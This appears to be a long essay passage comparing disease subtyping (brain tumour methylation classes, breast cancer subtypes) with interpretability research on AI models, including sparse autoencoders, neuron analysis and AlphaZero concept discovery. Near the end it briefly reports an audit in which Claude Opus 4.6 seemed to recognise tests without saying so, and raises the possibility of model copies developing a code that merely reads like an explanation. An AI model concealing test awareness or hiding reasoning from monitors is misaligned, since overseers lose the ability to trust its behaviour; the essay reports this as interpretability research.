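Pilocytic astrocytoma is usually a slow-growing tumour of children and young people, and around 95% of patients live at least ten years if surgeons can remove all of it. A few such tumours look more dangerous under the microscope, with many dividing cells or patches of dead tissue. Pathologists had not settled whether these were a separate disease. The five classes that Capper's team had found outside the WHO list included a provisional one for these tumours.

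In *Anaplastic astrocytoma with piloid features, a novel molecular class of IDH wildtype* (2018), Reinhardt, Stichel and colleagues examined 102 tumours from hospitals in several countries. ("Piloid" refers to the cells' thin, hair-like extensions.) The researchers plotted these tumours with 158 others from 12 known classes using t-SNE, a method that places samples with similar profiles close together on a flat map. Of the 102, 83 formed their own group and the other 19 fell in or near known classes.

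Reinhardt and colleagues first defined the new class as a rectangle on the t-SNE map, from −20 to 2 on one axis and from −10 to 10 on the other. Nobody could use this rectangle to diagnose a future patient, because the axes of a t-SNE map have no fixed meaning and a new run can move every point. Hierarchical clustering of the same data recovered 81 of the 83 tumours. It also showed two possible subgroups, but the team did not split the class because the subgroups did not appear consistently in repeated analyses and had no obvious clinical differences.

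The better evidence came from measurements that had played no part in the grouping:

- 80% of the tumours had lost CDKN2A/B, genes that restrain cell division.
- 75% of those with full results had a change in one growth-signalling pathway. Ordinary pilocytic astrocytomas usually have one too, but most often a fusion of the gene BRAF, which only 20% of the new class had.
- 45% had a mutation in the gene ATRX or had lost its protein.
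- The median age was 41.5, and 74% of the tumours were in the lower back part of the skull.

Survival was worse than with ordinary pilocytic astrocytoma but better than with the usual adult glioblastoma. A deleted gene is harder to dismiss as a point on a continuous range than the raised inflammatory markers in the sepsis subtypes are. None of these alterations occurs in every tumour in the class, and they also occur in other tumours, so the class looks like one of Boyd's clusters of properties rather than a kind like gold.

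As a small outside check, the team added 29 tumours from an American cancer database to the map. Ten of them, from seven patients, fell into the new group, and these also tended to have ATRX alterations. The survival evidence was weaker, because Reinhardt and colleagues had outcomes for only 41 of the 83 patients and no systematic record of their treatment.

### What the expert panels asked for

The WHO's editors rely on specialists to sift such proposals. In 2014 a meeting in Haarlem produced the *International Society of Neuropathology-Haarlem Consensus Guidelines for Nervous System Tumor Classification*, which recommended defining each kind of tumour narrowly, so that different pathologists reach the same diagnosis and the diagnosis is useful for prediction and treatment. For each kind, experts were to decide whether molecular information was required, suggested or unnecessary.

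A consortium called cIMPACT-NOW then considered the new candidates. "NOW" stands for "Not Official WHO", but WHO representatives attended the consortium's 2019 meeting in Utrecht because work on the next edition of the WHO classification was about to begin, according to the International Society of Neuropathology. Participants debated a list of possible new types one by one, and their recommendations appeared in *cIMPACT-NOW update 6* (Louis, Wesseling and colleagues, 2020).

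The WHO's 2021 edition added 22 types, including high-grade astrocytoma with piloid features, the new name for Reinhardt's class. Three of the 22 were provisional because they seemed distinct but the editors wanted more published studies. The editors held back another candidate, defined by a fusion of the gene PATZ1. Unpublished data suggested that it had a distinct molecular signature, but the editors apparently also wanted a body of published cases that were similar in other ways, and the few in print varied widely in appearance and clinical course.

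cIMPACT-NOW has since proposed more explicit criteria for new tumour types, according to *Imaging diagnosis of adult-type diffuse gliomas in the era of WHO CNS5* (2026). They include a distinct clinical picture, molecular clustering and driver alterations, which are the genetic changes that make a tumour grow.

At least nine people who signed the Utrecht recommendations had also co-authored the 2018 paper by Capper's team, so the panel was not an independent check on the classifier. Some overlap was probably unavoidable because few specialists know these rare tumours well, but a panel with more outsiders might have asked for better survival data first.

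### Patients at the edge of the class

A match on methylation profiling is an essential criterion for the piloid diagnosis, and *Pediatric CNS tumors and 2021 WHO classification* (2024) notes that only the methylation profile currently defines this type. This makes the diagnosis circular, so if the classifier wrongly leaves a tumour out, no other test can correct the error.

*A High-Grade Glioma, Not Elsewhere Classified in an Older Adult* (2024) describes a 72-year-old man whose tumour had features of both the piloid type and glioblastoma. The classifier found no match. His final diagnosis was "not elsewhere classified", which reflected the uncertainty but left his doctors without a standard treatment.

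*Clinicopathological and molecular characteristics of adult cerebellar malignant gliomas* (2026) describes a 23-year-old man whose tumour looked piloid under the microscope. The Heidelberg classifier, which was developed from Capper's, placed it among the adult diffuse gliomas with a score of 0.93. A classifier from Bethesda placed it in an intermediate-grade category rather than a piloid one.

Doctors also accept scores below the threshold. *High-grade astrocytoma with piloid features (HGAP)*, a 2021 report from the Charité hospital in Berlin, describes six patients with the new diagnosis. One had a score of 0.85 and another 0.58. The Heidelberg group itself accepts scores down to 0.84 if there is no strong evidence against the match, discards those below 0.5, and looks for supporting evidence in between, for example by sequencing a relevant gene. That seems sensible, but it means the same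 score can lead to different diagnoses in different hospitals.

### The classifier in 2025 and 2026

A company called Heidelberg Epignostix now sells the Heidelberg classifier. According to *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* (2025), the classifier's developers have added many thousands of tumours to the original reference set, and a newer model, MNP-Flex, accepts data from different measuring technologies. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and the US National Cancer Institute have built alternatives.

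Each new version of the software can change old diagnoses. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* (2022) covers a whole country's childhood cases over a set period. When the researchers reran the samples through a newer version, more of them matched a class and several diagnoses changed. New classes continue to emerge by the same route as the piloid one. *Diffuse astrocytoma, AYA-type, frequently MAPK-altered* (2025) describes 47 tumours that matched a class already in the software under the provisional-sounding name "subtype B", and finds that they are typical of adolescents and young adults.

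The scores add up to 1, so they measure how well each class fits compared with the others, and a sample that resembles none of the classes can still score highly for the closest one. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* (2026) tested the Heidelberg and Bethesda classifiers on 96 children's samples. Methylation agreed with the full pathological diagnosis in 66 of 75 brain and spinal tumours, but both classifiers occasionally gave confident labels to tissue that was not a tumour. The consortium's current guidance on using methylation profiling in diagnosis, Aldape, Capper and colleagues' *CIMPACT-NOW update 9*, mainly advises reading the result together with the scans, the patient's history, the microscope slide and other genetic findings.

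### Breast cancer subtypes

The breast cancer subtypes are older and took a messier route. In 2000 Charles Perou and colleagues measured the activity of about 8,000 genes in 65 tissue samples from 42 people. They had sampled 20 of the tumours twice, before and after chemotherapy. This let them pick 496 genes whose activity differed more between tumours than between two samples of the same tumour, which is a neat way to discard noise before clustering. Hierarchical clustering then produced four main groups, and later work split the largest:

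| Subtype | Main feature |
|---|---|
| Luminal A | Responds to oestrogen, grows slowly |
| Luminal B | Responds to oestrogen, grows faster |
| HER2-enriched | High activity of HER2, a growth-signal gene, and its neighbours |
| Basal-like | Usually lacks oestrogen receptors and extra HER2 |
| Normal-like | Resembles healthy breast tissue |

A clustering tree built from one set of tumours can't be used to diagnose a new patient, so research groups wrote rules for assigning new tumours to subtypes, each with its own list of genes. Different rules often put the same tumour in different subtypes. *Systematic assessment of prognostic gene signatures for breast cancer shows distinct influence* compares two of them on 947 tumours and reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.54. Of the tumours classified as luminal A under one rule, 40.7% were luminal B under the other. Agreement was much higher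 for basal-like tumours, at 86.5%.

The second of those rules, PAM50, became the standard. It assigns a tumour to the subtype whose centroid correlates most strongly with the tumour's activity across a fixed list of 50 genes. Researchers still use it. *Identification of a nuclear transcriptional module associated with ERα and E2F/FOXM1 signaling*, from August 2026, applies it to 65 samples.

A tumour's assigned subtype can vary even when the genes and centroids are fixed. Analysts usually subtract each gene's average across the batch before comparing a tumour with the centroids. A gene activity of 6 is high in a batch that averages 4 and low in one that averages 8, so a patient's subtype can depend on who else is in the study. It can also depend on the chip used to measure gene activity. In *Microarray-Based RNA Profiling of Breast Cancer* (2014), 40 of 243 tumours changed subtype when researchers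 used a different chip.

Newer methods classify each tumour without reference to a batch. *RNA sequencing-based single sample predictors of molecular subtype and risk of recurrence* (2022) reports that one such predictor matched the nearest-centroid label in 85% of 2,412 patients (kappa 0.78). An older single-sample method, AIMS, matched it in 70%. The nearest-centroid method left 55 of these patients (2.3%) unclassified, whereas 12% of the brain tumours went unclassified in 2018.

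The errors tend to involve particular pairs of subtypes. *Effect of cross-platform gene-expression, computational methods on breast cancer subtyping in PALOMA-2* (2024) finds many tumours almost equally close to two centroids, mostly luminal A and luminal B, luminal B and HER2-enriched, or HER2-enriched and basal-like. Tumours rarely fall between luminal A and basal-like. This is roughly what one would expect if at least some of the subtypes were parts of a continuum, with the clearest cases at the ends.

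### Stains in place of gene activity

Gene-activity tests are expensive, and pathologists already stained breast tumours for the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2. In 2011 an influential expert panel that meets in St Gallen, Switzerland, recommended choosing treatment by subtype. It accepted these stains, plus one for Ki-67, a protein in dividing cells, as a substitute for gene-activity tests. For example, luminal A patients would generally receive only hormone-blocking drugs, while most basal-like patients would need chemotherapy.

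The stains are a rough substitute for PAM50. *The Prediction Analysis of Microarray 50 (PAM50) Gene Expression Classifier* (2023) reports that the two methods disagreed on 17 of 42 tumours from Hungarian patients, and that the stains missed all six basal-like tumours. These patients had been hard to assess, so the disagreement is probably smaller in ordinary practice, but it is large enough to affect treatment.

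By the standard of the diabetes comparisons, single markers already provided much of the clusters' practical value. Doctors were already giving tamoxifen to women whose tumours had oestrogen receptors and trastuzumab to those with extra HER2, and the trials behind these drugs had selected patients by the single marker, not by subtype. The clusters mainly helped by identifying basal-like cancer, which is common in women who inherit a faulty BRCA1 gene, and by separating slow-growing from fast-growing luminal tumours. A cut-off on the continuous Ki-67 scale can also separate the luminal tumours approximately.

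### Why these categories were accepted

Both systems gave doctors a written rule for classifying new patients, and both tied their groups to biology that specialists already trusted, such as receptors, mutations and cells of origin. SENECA's sepsis subtypes also had a fixed rule, but they weren't tied to anything comparable to a receptor or a deleted gene. The biological link probably mattered more than statistical agreement, because the two breast cancer rules agreed with each other only somewhat better than the sepsis groupings did.

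The categories also had consequences for patients, though the evidence for this varies in strength. In medulloblastoma, a brain cancer that mainly affects children, two methylation subgroups common in very young children have different survival rates, and trial data suggest that particular chemotherapy regimens help the group with the worse outlook. For the piloid type, the WHO accepted a difference in prognosis without evidence that patients needed different treatment.

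Medical experts sometimes accept categories they cannot see, as the brain tumour classes show. In 171 of the patients in Capper's series, the classifier identified a subgroup that the microscope alone could not have revealed. The WHO accepted one class with "piloid" in its name, even though only 31 of the 74 tumours whose slides Reinhardt's team reviewed looked mainly piloid. Another 34 looked at least partly like glioblastoma, and nine looked like a third kind of tumour.

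The experts wanted a second line of evidence, such as a gene deletion, a typical age or a different survival curve, so that they did not have to rely on the clustering alone. This is a less demanding requirement than the explanations of individual predictions that doctors and philosophers have argued over. The breast cancer panel preferred stains, which were cheap and which nearly every hospital already had. Visibility does not explain this preference, because pathologists can't see a tumour's gene activity in a stain for four proteins, just as they can't see methylation.

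## Applying the same tests to concepts inside AI models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers produces a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers for every token. The model computes with these numbers, which make up its internal activity, but nobody chose what any of them should mean. To find out which concepts a model uses, researchers run an algorithm that proposes features, each a pattern of activity that may stand for one concept. They then have to test whether the proposed features are meaningful, as Seymour's team did with its four kinds of sepsis.

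Early work found that some of a model's neurons, the units that each output a single number, respond to unrelated things, so a neuron doesn't always correspond to a single concept. One famous example, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of neuron activity. Nearly perpendicular directions rarely interfere with one another if only a few concepts are active at once.

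### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It has two parts:

1. The encoder takes the model's activity for one token, $x$, and computes a much longer list, $z$, with one number for each feature. Most of these numbers are zero.
2. The decoder has a fixed direction $d_j$ for each feature $j$. It rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength $z_j$.

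Training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=E\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right],\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity $\hat{x}$, and $b$ is a constant. The second term adds up the strengths of all the features, so it penalises using many at once, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is. For example, if the activity is the two numbers 3 and 4, one feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it exactly at strength 5. Two features, one for each number, can also rebuild it exactly, at strengths 3 and 4. The penalty is 5λ with one feature and 7λ with two, so training favours the single feature. Some newer versions, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

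The autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 2,304 numbers from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using 73,728 possible features, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

The autoencoder's features come without names, so researchers collect passages that activate a feature strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They can score the description with a test called fuzzing, in which a language model is given the description and new passages with some tokens marked. The model has to pick out the passages in which the feature was active on the marked tokens. The result can be expressed as an AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

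K-means is an extreme case of this procedure. If an autoencoder could use only one feature at a time, always at strength 1, its reconstruction error would be the within-cluster sum of squares and its directions would be centroids. MacQueen's sender had to choose one of k messages, whereas a sparse autoencoder can combine several features. With both methods, the analyst chooses how many categories to look for, and the algorithm will produce candidates whatever the data look like.

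Features in an AI model differ from patient subtypes in two ways. A sepsis patient belongs to one subtype, but a token can activate 160 features, so the claim to test is that the model's activity is built from these features, not that tokens fall into separate groups. Researchers can also run experiments on a model that doctors can't run on a patient, such as scrambling its weights, rerunning it on the same sentence, or removing a single feature to see what changes.

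### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) built a null model from several Pythia open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals, which left the networks useless at predicting text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the original and randomized networks, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model label and score them.

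In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the real and scrambled networks overlapped. The scrambled networks scored relatively low in the smallest models, so people can sometimes use the scores to distinguish the two, but the difference shrank in larger models. In another control, the team gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the resulting features scored close to chance.

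The control suggests that the good scores came from the network's input vectors. A scrambled network still receives the same vector each time it reads "dog", and some trace of that vector survives the random layers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "dog" and the label will be accurate, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. A good score is evidence that the label describes when the feature is active, but it is weak evidence that training gave the model the concept, just as near-perfect correlations in the depression replication were weak evidence of a link between brain and symptoms.

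Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had missed. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the scrambled models. High entropy doesn't prove abstraction, because the meaningless control also had it, but a feature that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate label is harder to dismiss.

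Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and handicapped the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random. In another, they fixed the encoder at random, so that training could not choose which contexts would activate each feature. In a third, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on four standard measures:

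| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activity's variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to what the model does | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The figures seem to come from the third version, which was not entirely random. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder was also free to learn. Even so, if features that have to stay near random directions do about as well as trained ones, good results on these measures can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

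### Looking for features that are known to exist

Researchers can make artificial activity with known features, whereas doctors have no patients whose true subtypes they know in advance. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They set four kinds of autoencoder to use the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. They counted a true feature as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

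When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of them. The other three kinds of autoencoder found almost none. One found 3, even though it accounted for about 67% of the variance.

The researchers then made some features far more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. The most common appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four autoencoders now accounted for 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, while the other three each found only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features supply nearly 60% of the activity, so an autoencoder can rebuild most of it without finding any rare features.

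This experiment assumes the superposition hypothesis, that activity is a sum of separate directions. If real models work differently, success on the artificial data wouldn't carry over to them, and failure might matter less.

### Training the autoencoder twice

Researchers can easily test replication here by retraining an autoencoder on the same model and text with different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with autoencoders of about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They found similar disagreement across three models and two datasets.

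This is a much easier test than the one SENECA's subtypes failed in Stockholm and Oxford, because those hospitals had different patients and here only the starting point changed. TopK autoencoders, which did best on the artificial data, were less consistent than the older kind with a penalty, even when both used the same number of active features, possibly because real activity isn't structured like the artificial data. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way of dividing up activity but should not be taken for a complete list of what the model uses.

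In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The stable features, those likely to reappear, contributed most to rebuilding the model's activity and preserving its predictions. Each unstable feature contributed little, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. But the unstable features tended to occupy the same limited region of the space in each run, so they were not pure noise.

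This resembles MacQueen's disk, which stays the same however k-means cuts it, and the sepsis data, in which continuous axes recurred more consistently than clusters. A researcher might therefore trust the region a group of unstable features covers, but not any single feature's label.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled distinct features from several runs to build more stable autoencoders that rebuilt the activity as well as before. This is an improvement, but as with patients, stability alone doesn't show that the features are the model's own units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that two autoencoders can behave similarly on functional measures without having reproducible features.

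The choice of autoencoder size causes another disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether autoencoders converge on one complete list of basic features. The first experiment moved features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar feature already there, but others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller autoencoder's list had been incomplete. The second trained a new autoencoder on the directions of an existing one. Many of the existing autoencoder's features were combinations of simpler ones.

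The penalty in the loss helps to explain this. If "red" and "square" are two perpendicular features, each active at strength 1, representing a red square with both adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for red squares would need a strength of only √2, so the penalty would be lower, at about 1.4λ. When an autoencoder has spare features, training therefore tends to add such combinations for concepts that often occur together, whether or not the model treats the combination as a unit. The number of features is then as much the analyst's choice as the number of clusters was in the diabetes studies.

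### Features against simpler tools

Many researchers want features for a practical reason, such as detecting when a model is processing harmful text. The simple alternative is a linear probe. Given examples that people have already labelled, it finds a weight for each number in the activity and predicts the probability of the concept from the weighted sum:

$$P(\text{concept}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+c)}}$$

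An autoencoder computes its features from the same activity, so they can't contain more information about the concept than $x$ does. Likewise, the diabetes clusters couldn't contain more information than the measurements used to compute them. Features could still help if labelled examples were scarce or unreliable, because choosing among a few relevant features is easier than fitting thousands of weights.

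*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes when there are few examples, when one class is much rarer than the other, when some labels are wrong, and when the test data differ from the training data. The features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but giving researchers the option of using them alongside ordinary probes did not consistently improve predictions.

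Features did no better at steering, which means changing a model's activity to influence what it writes. *AxBench* (2025) compares methods for getting a model to include a given concept in its answers, and autoencoders performed worse than simple baselines, including just asking for the concept in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was partly unfair because the benchmark used poorly chosen and poorly labelled features. When they selected and labelled features using known examples, autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small set of additional weights.

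That rebuttal shows that the directions needed for steering were often present. However, its method loses part of an autoencoder's appeal, which is that it doesn't need examples of the concept in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that features chosen only for their interpretability affected the model's output to a surprising degree in the way their labels suggested.

### The model's own neurons

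Neurons are an even simpler baseline because they need no second network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders do. Goodfire, the company behind the Alzheimer's work, then published two stronger claims in autumn 2026.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. He traces the messy neurons in one famous image model to flaws in its design. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements, with no change in size or training data. He also audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 90% had one main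 job, another 7% had two related ones, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure.

Some of this change depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards these as offshoots of one function, but a stricter judge could count two. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how functions are counted and on how much weak activity is ignored. Researchers had the same difficulty deciding how many kinds of sepsis or diabetes there were.

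*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) justifies ignoring weak neuron activity by testing a model without it. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in another Qwen model raised its prediction error (the loss used in training) by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on the strong responses, which are the easiest to describe. But the 2.9% is an average, so the model could still make large errors on unusual text.

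Using neurons also partly avoids the replication problem, because two teams studying the same model will examine the same neurons, with no random seed or dictionary size to choose. But this agreement is built into the method, as it is when researchers assign patients to fixed centroids, and a model retrained from a different starting point could divide the same computation among its neurons differently.

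The dispute over superposition is also unsettled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to, but not in the neurons. If that is right, the residual stream can mix concepts together even if individual neurons mostly don't. Heap's and Korznikov's autoencoders both worked on the residual stream, so the Goodfire results don't remove the need for a way to interpret it.

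### Changing a feature and watching the model

In TriMaster, each patient took several drugs in turn. A researcher studying a model can make a closer comparison by running it twice on the same sentence and changing only one feature. If $y(x)$ measures some behaviour when the activity is $x$, the average effect of adding feature $j$ at strength $\alpha$ is

$$\Delta_j=E\big[y(x+\alpha d_j)-y(x)\big]$$

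The subtraction removes everything else about the sentence. The experiment still needs a control, because pushing the model's activity far enough in almost any direction will change the output. For a fair comparison, researchers can add a random vector of the same length and check whether the feature has a larger or more specific effect.

The strictest results so far are discouraging for autoencoders. Korznikov's team tested whether editing a feature could change one thing the model does without disturbing others. The partly random autoencoders did as well as the trained ones, so a successful edit, though useful, doesn't establish that the feature is one of the model's natural units.

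Adding a feature can show that it is sufficient to cause a behaviour, even if the model normally produces that behaviour in some other way. Removing the feature shows whether the model was relying on it, though another feature may take over and hide the effect.

A good label also doesn't guarantee a matching effect, because researchers usually write labels from the text that activates a feature. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an example from Llama 3.1. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. From its inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix two unrelated topics, religion and computer security, and an automated description of those inputs doesn't mention John. When Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute,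 they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May reports a related, preliminary result: a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. This would let researchers choose features for an experiment before running it. It also fits the idea that researchers need to know what a feature affects as well as what activates it.

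In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models using neurons they had selected without any training, and did about as well as trained methods. The same neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Predicting when a feature will be active

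The pathologists who learned to spot tumour cells beside fat had to recognise a machine's category in new images. In the equivalent test for an AI model, a person or, more often, a second model uses a label to predict the first model's activity on new text. Tigges and colleagues ran three versions of this test on neurons, using labels written by AI agents.

In the first test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and decided whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because a judge that knew only that a neuron had something to do with sport could rule out most random passages without knowing whether the neuron responded to tennis or to injuries. The 95% figure is also harder to interpret for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the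 judge is 95% accurate on passages of both kinds, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every passage it correctly flags.

In the second, more demanding version, the team removed a neuron's activity, which damaged the model's predictions, then replaced it with values the judge had estimated from the neuron's description. For strong activity, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, so the description captured much of the information the rest of the model used from the neuron. Finally, the team used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens had. This is good evidence that the descriptions did more than summarize the examples they came from.

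*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that such results depend on which texts the researchers used. People want to understand models mainly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so the post suggests testing descriptions on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), gibberish, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A sepsis subtype that appears only at the original 12 hospitals has a similar weakness. The post reports no experiments of its own, so it gives a reason to run more tests but no evidence that the descriptions fail.

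A feature with a poor score might still stand for a real concept. Labels consist of ordinary words, so the feature might score badly because people have no word for that concept.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept most of these findings and still argue that critics have judged the method on the wrong task. *Position* (2025) distinguishes between acting on a concept researchers already have in mind and discovering one they don't. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only look for a concept someone has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder returns a list of candidates. The paper suggests using autoencoders to find unexpected concepts that bias a model's output or predict patients' health.

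Goodfire and Prima Mente used a sparse autoencoder in this way to find that a model was relying on the length of DNA fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. A probe could have revealed this only if someone had already suspected that fragment length mattered. Once the researchers had the idea, they could test it without the autoencoder, so it hardly mattered whether training the autoencoder again would have produced the same features.

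This seems to be the best case for the method, but the proof has to come from the later test. If none of an autoencoder's 73,728 features had anything to do with a disease, about 370 would still be associated with it at p < 0.005 by chance. Researchers therefore need to check the candidates on new data, as the depression studies did for brain connections.

The argument also doesn't support the claim that autoencoders find *the* concepts a model uses. A method can produce good suggestions even if it misses many rare features and gives different answers on different runs. When autoencoders are used only for suggestions, the failed replications mainly mean that researchers should run them several times and look at all the results.

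### Research priorities in late 2026

The laboratories that did much of this work have become less interested in a complete list of features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to problems on which it could measure progress. One reason he gave was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

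Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its interpretability team used to concentrate on breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail. Investigators increasingly need to know why a model misbehaved, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey doesn't call the older project a failure, but the change means fewer people at Anthropic are trying to finish it.

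One of the newer tools describes a model's activity patterns in words instead of using a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write these descriptions and another copy to rebuild the patterns from them. The descriptions became more informative as training went on. When the team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so.

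The training, however, rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the words to be true. Using artificial data, Korznikov showed that an ordinary sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while recovering few of the true underlying features. Similarly, two copies of a language model might in principle develop a code that reads like an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main audit findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

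Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June describes a "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoder as a preliminary result. Clustering has also returned in a modest role, as a way to improve the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons contribute. The J-lens translates activity in a model's middle layers into the concepts it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting activity into clusters, fitting a separate translation for each, and learning how much weight to give each one. The weights mostly served to discard clusters that gave poor readings. Because the researchers could measure whether the readings improved, they didn't have to decide whether those clusters were real.

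## Overseeing AI systems whose concepts people do not share

The researchers who improved the J-lens could measure whether its readings got better. People who oversee an AI system often have no such measure. To check the system's reasons for recommending a plan, they need someone to put those reasons in terms they can understand and test. If a system advises a doctor to stop a drug because the patient's kidneys are failing, the doctor can order a blood test, but if the reason is a pattern nobody has a word for, the doctor doesn't know what to look for.

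### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct attempt to make such patterns understandable to people comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that the program used and people did not.

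They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity. For a given position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and worse lines that it considered. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, the activity $z_t^+$ at each step $t$ of that plan should point further in the concept's direction than the activity $z_t^-$ in a worse line. The researchers therefore solved

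$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

Minimising the sum of the entries' sizes favours a direction that involves few neurons. The inequality has to hold by some margin, or a list of zeros would satisfy it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

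Most of the resulting directions were useless, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a direction could be taught. For each direction, the team collected positions that exemplified it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

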